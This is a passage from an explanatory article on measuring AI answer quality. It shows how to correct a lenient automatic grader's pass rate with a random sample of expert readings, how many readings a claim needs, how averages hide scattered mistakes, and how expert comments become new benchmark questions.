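This gives 84% + (74% − 85%) = 73%. Survey statisticians call it a difference estimator.

The 11 points come from only 100 answers, so another sample would give a slightly different figure. To find the standard error, we score each sampled answer −1 if only the grader passed it, +1 if only the experts did, and 0 if they agreed. The scores average −0.11 and their squares average 15/100, or 0.15, so the variance is 0.15 − 0.11² = 0.1379. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 73%, or roughly 66% to 80%, which excludes the grader's own figure of 84%.

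Without the grader, the experts would have reported 74%, with a standard error of 4.4 points. To reduce that to the 3.7 points they got with the grader, they would have had to read about 140 answers instead of 100, so the grader saved them about 40 readings. A grader that agreed with them more often would save more. But if the grader and the experts had disagreed on 30 answers, with 20 passed only by the grader and 10 only by the experts, the standard error with the grader would have been 5.4 points, and the experts would have done better to use their own marks alone.

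Kappa is a poor guide to whether a score needs correcting. Here kappa is 0.55, not far below the PRBench graders' figures, and the grader's pass rate is 11 points too high. If the 15 disagreements had been split almost evenly, with eight passed only by the grader and seven only by the experts, kappa would be only slightly higher, at 0.61, but the pass rate would be just one point too high. A study that reports kappa should therefore also report whether the grader tends to pass too many answers or too few.

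Automatic grades need a separate correction for each model, because a grader can be harsher on one model than another. DeepSeek's agreement with the human marks also varied by model in Nagarkar and colleagues' study, with a tau of 0.37 on its own answers and 0.02 on those of the untrained Mistral. In the physics study, people gave student and AI essays almost the same average marks (66.2 and 66.4), but the automatic graders usually marked the AI essays lower.

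The corrected 73% is also only an estimate of what these particular experts would have passed. Stricter experts who passed 70 of the same 100 answers would have produced a corrected rate of 69%, and the standard error doesn't include this variation between experts.

### Random samples and hand-picked ones

The correction works only if the experts review a random sample of answers. The grader is much too lenient, wrongly passing roughly 130 answers in the full set, but experts who saved time by reading only the answers it failed would see none of these. In the table, experts passed two of the 15 answers that the grader failed, or 13%. At that rate, they would probably pass about seven of 50 failed answers and conclude that the grader is too strict.

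Hand-picking answers is still useful for finding faults. Experts might read the longest answers, those on which two automatic graders disagree, or those about drug doses. They will find more mistakes per hour this way, but they can't use the share of bad answers in this selection to estimate the share in the whole set.

Evaluators can combine the two methods by sampling at random *within* groups and weighting each group's result by its share of the full set. In the example, experts passed 72 of the 85 answers that the grader passed and two of the 15 that it failed. The grader passed 84% of the full set, so the estimate is 84% × 72/85 + 16% × 2/15, or 73% again. Evaluators could then read extra answers from a group that worries them without distorting the total.

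### How many answers does a claim need?

The number of expert readings needed grows quickly as the claim becomes more precise. The next table assumes a much larger pool of answers than in the example, with the same pass rate and pattern of disagreement. The last column assumes 4.7 minutes per reading, the median time lawyers took to score one legal answer in JudgmentBench.

| 95% margin of error | Expert readings without the grader | Readings with the correction | Time for one expert, with the correction |
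|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 74 | 53 | 4 hours |
| 5 points either way | 296 | 212 | 17 hours |
| 3 points either way | 821 | 589 | 46 hours |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many readings, and adding a second expert doubles the hours. Proofs take longer to review than legal answers, and annotators spent more than 500 hours marking steps for Hard2Verify. Pay varies at least as much as time. Sun and colleagues paid members of the public $10, plus small bonuses, for a task that took a median of 38 minutes. A practising lawyer would cost many times that.

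An evaluator needs more readings to compare two models than to score one. If each score has a standard error of 3.7 points and the samples are separate, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 5.2 points, so a gap smaller than about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

Claims about rare mistakes require experts to read the most answers. If experts read 100 random answers and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate about one sample of 100 in every 20 would contain no dangerous answers. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous answer in 1,000, they would need to read about 3,000 answers and find none, which would take about 235 hours at 4.7 minutes per answer.

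These calculations also assume that the answers are independent. The 108 answers that Zhang and colleagues' clinicians graded came from only 12 patient cases, each given to three models with three wordings of the request. An unusual case therefore affects nine answers, so the sample is less informative than 108 answers about 108 patients.

### Mistakes that an average conceals

A model that gets 97% of easy questions right might always fail on the same few topics, or it might make occasional mistakes on any topic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these happens, using 544 text and picture questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

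The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Random mistakes would explain much of this drop. A model that gets 3% of questions wrong at random will get all four answers in a family right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If its mistakes were concentrated in a few families, it would pass about 97% of families. The measured figure is much closer to 89%, which suggests that the mistakes are scattered. The five models also got at least one answer right in every family, so they did not fail completely on any kind of question.

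Expert reviewers can also check for scattered mistakes. An expert with time to read 100 answers could review answers to four versions each of 25 questions, instead of one version each of 100 questions. She would learn more about the model's consistency but cover fewer topics.

The versions of a question should differ in wording, because asking it ten times in the same words can make a model look more consistent than it is. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked four older models the same questions in seven equivalent wordings and also repeated each wording. It reports that in 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the wording altered whether an answer was correct more often than repeating the question did. In one of them, the small model Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings.

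All 30 models that Zhang and colleagues tested made worse decisions on average when a doctor's request was broad instead of focused on the task at hand. The median drop was 10.5 points out of 100. A benchmark that uses only carefully focused questions may therefore overstate how well a model would serve a busy doctor.

### From comments to new questions

An expert who explains a failing score gives the team material for a new test. For example, she might note that the answer "rejects the 3% reading, then says the drug works because 0.03 is below 0.05". The team can add a penalty for this mistake to the rubric and write several questions likely to elicit it, with different drugs and p-values. They should also include a control question where confidence is reasonable, such as one about a drug that has lowered blood pressure in five large, well-run trials.

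Comments are more useful when they separate what is wrong from what is missing. When Zhang and colleagues' models planned a patient's first tests, they omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got only 0.3% wrong. Some left out hepatitis B screening or a baseline hearing check. When the models judged how far the cancer had spread, they omitted 3.1% of the required decisions but got 48.2% wrong. New questions about first tests should therefore make the model work out which tests are needed, and questions about spread should use cases where the staging rules are easy to misapply.

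When a benchmark has thousands of criteria, software can help find a model's weak areas. Akyürek and colleagues used software to group criteria that required similar skills. In one group, on international corporate tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. An evaluator could ask tax lawyers to read Grok-4's answers in that group first.

Once new questions are public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions, and Akyürek and colleagues kept a private set of conversations to check for such training. Questions written from past failures also aren't a random sample of what people ask, so a low score on them doesn't mean a model has become worse. To measure change over time, evaluators need to keep a separate set of ordinary questions and grade the answers by the same rules each time.
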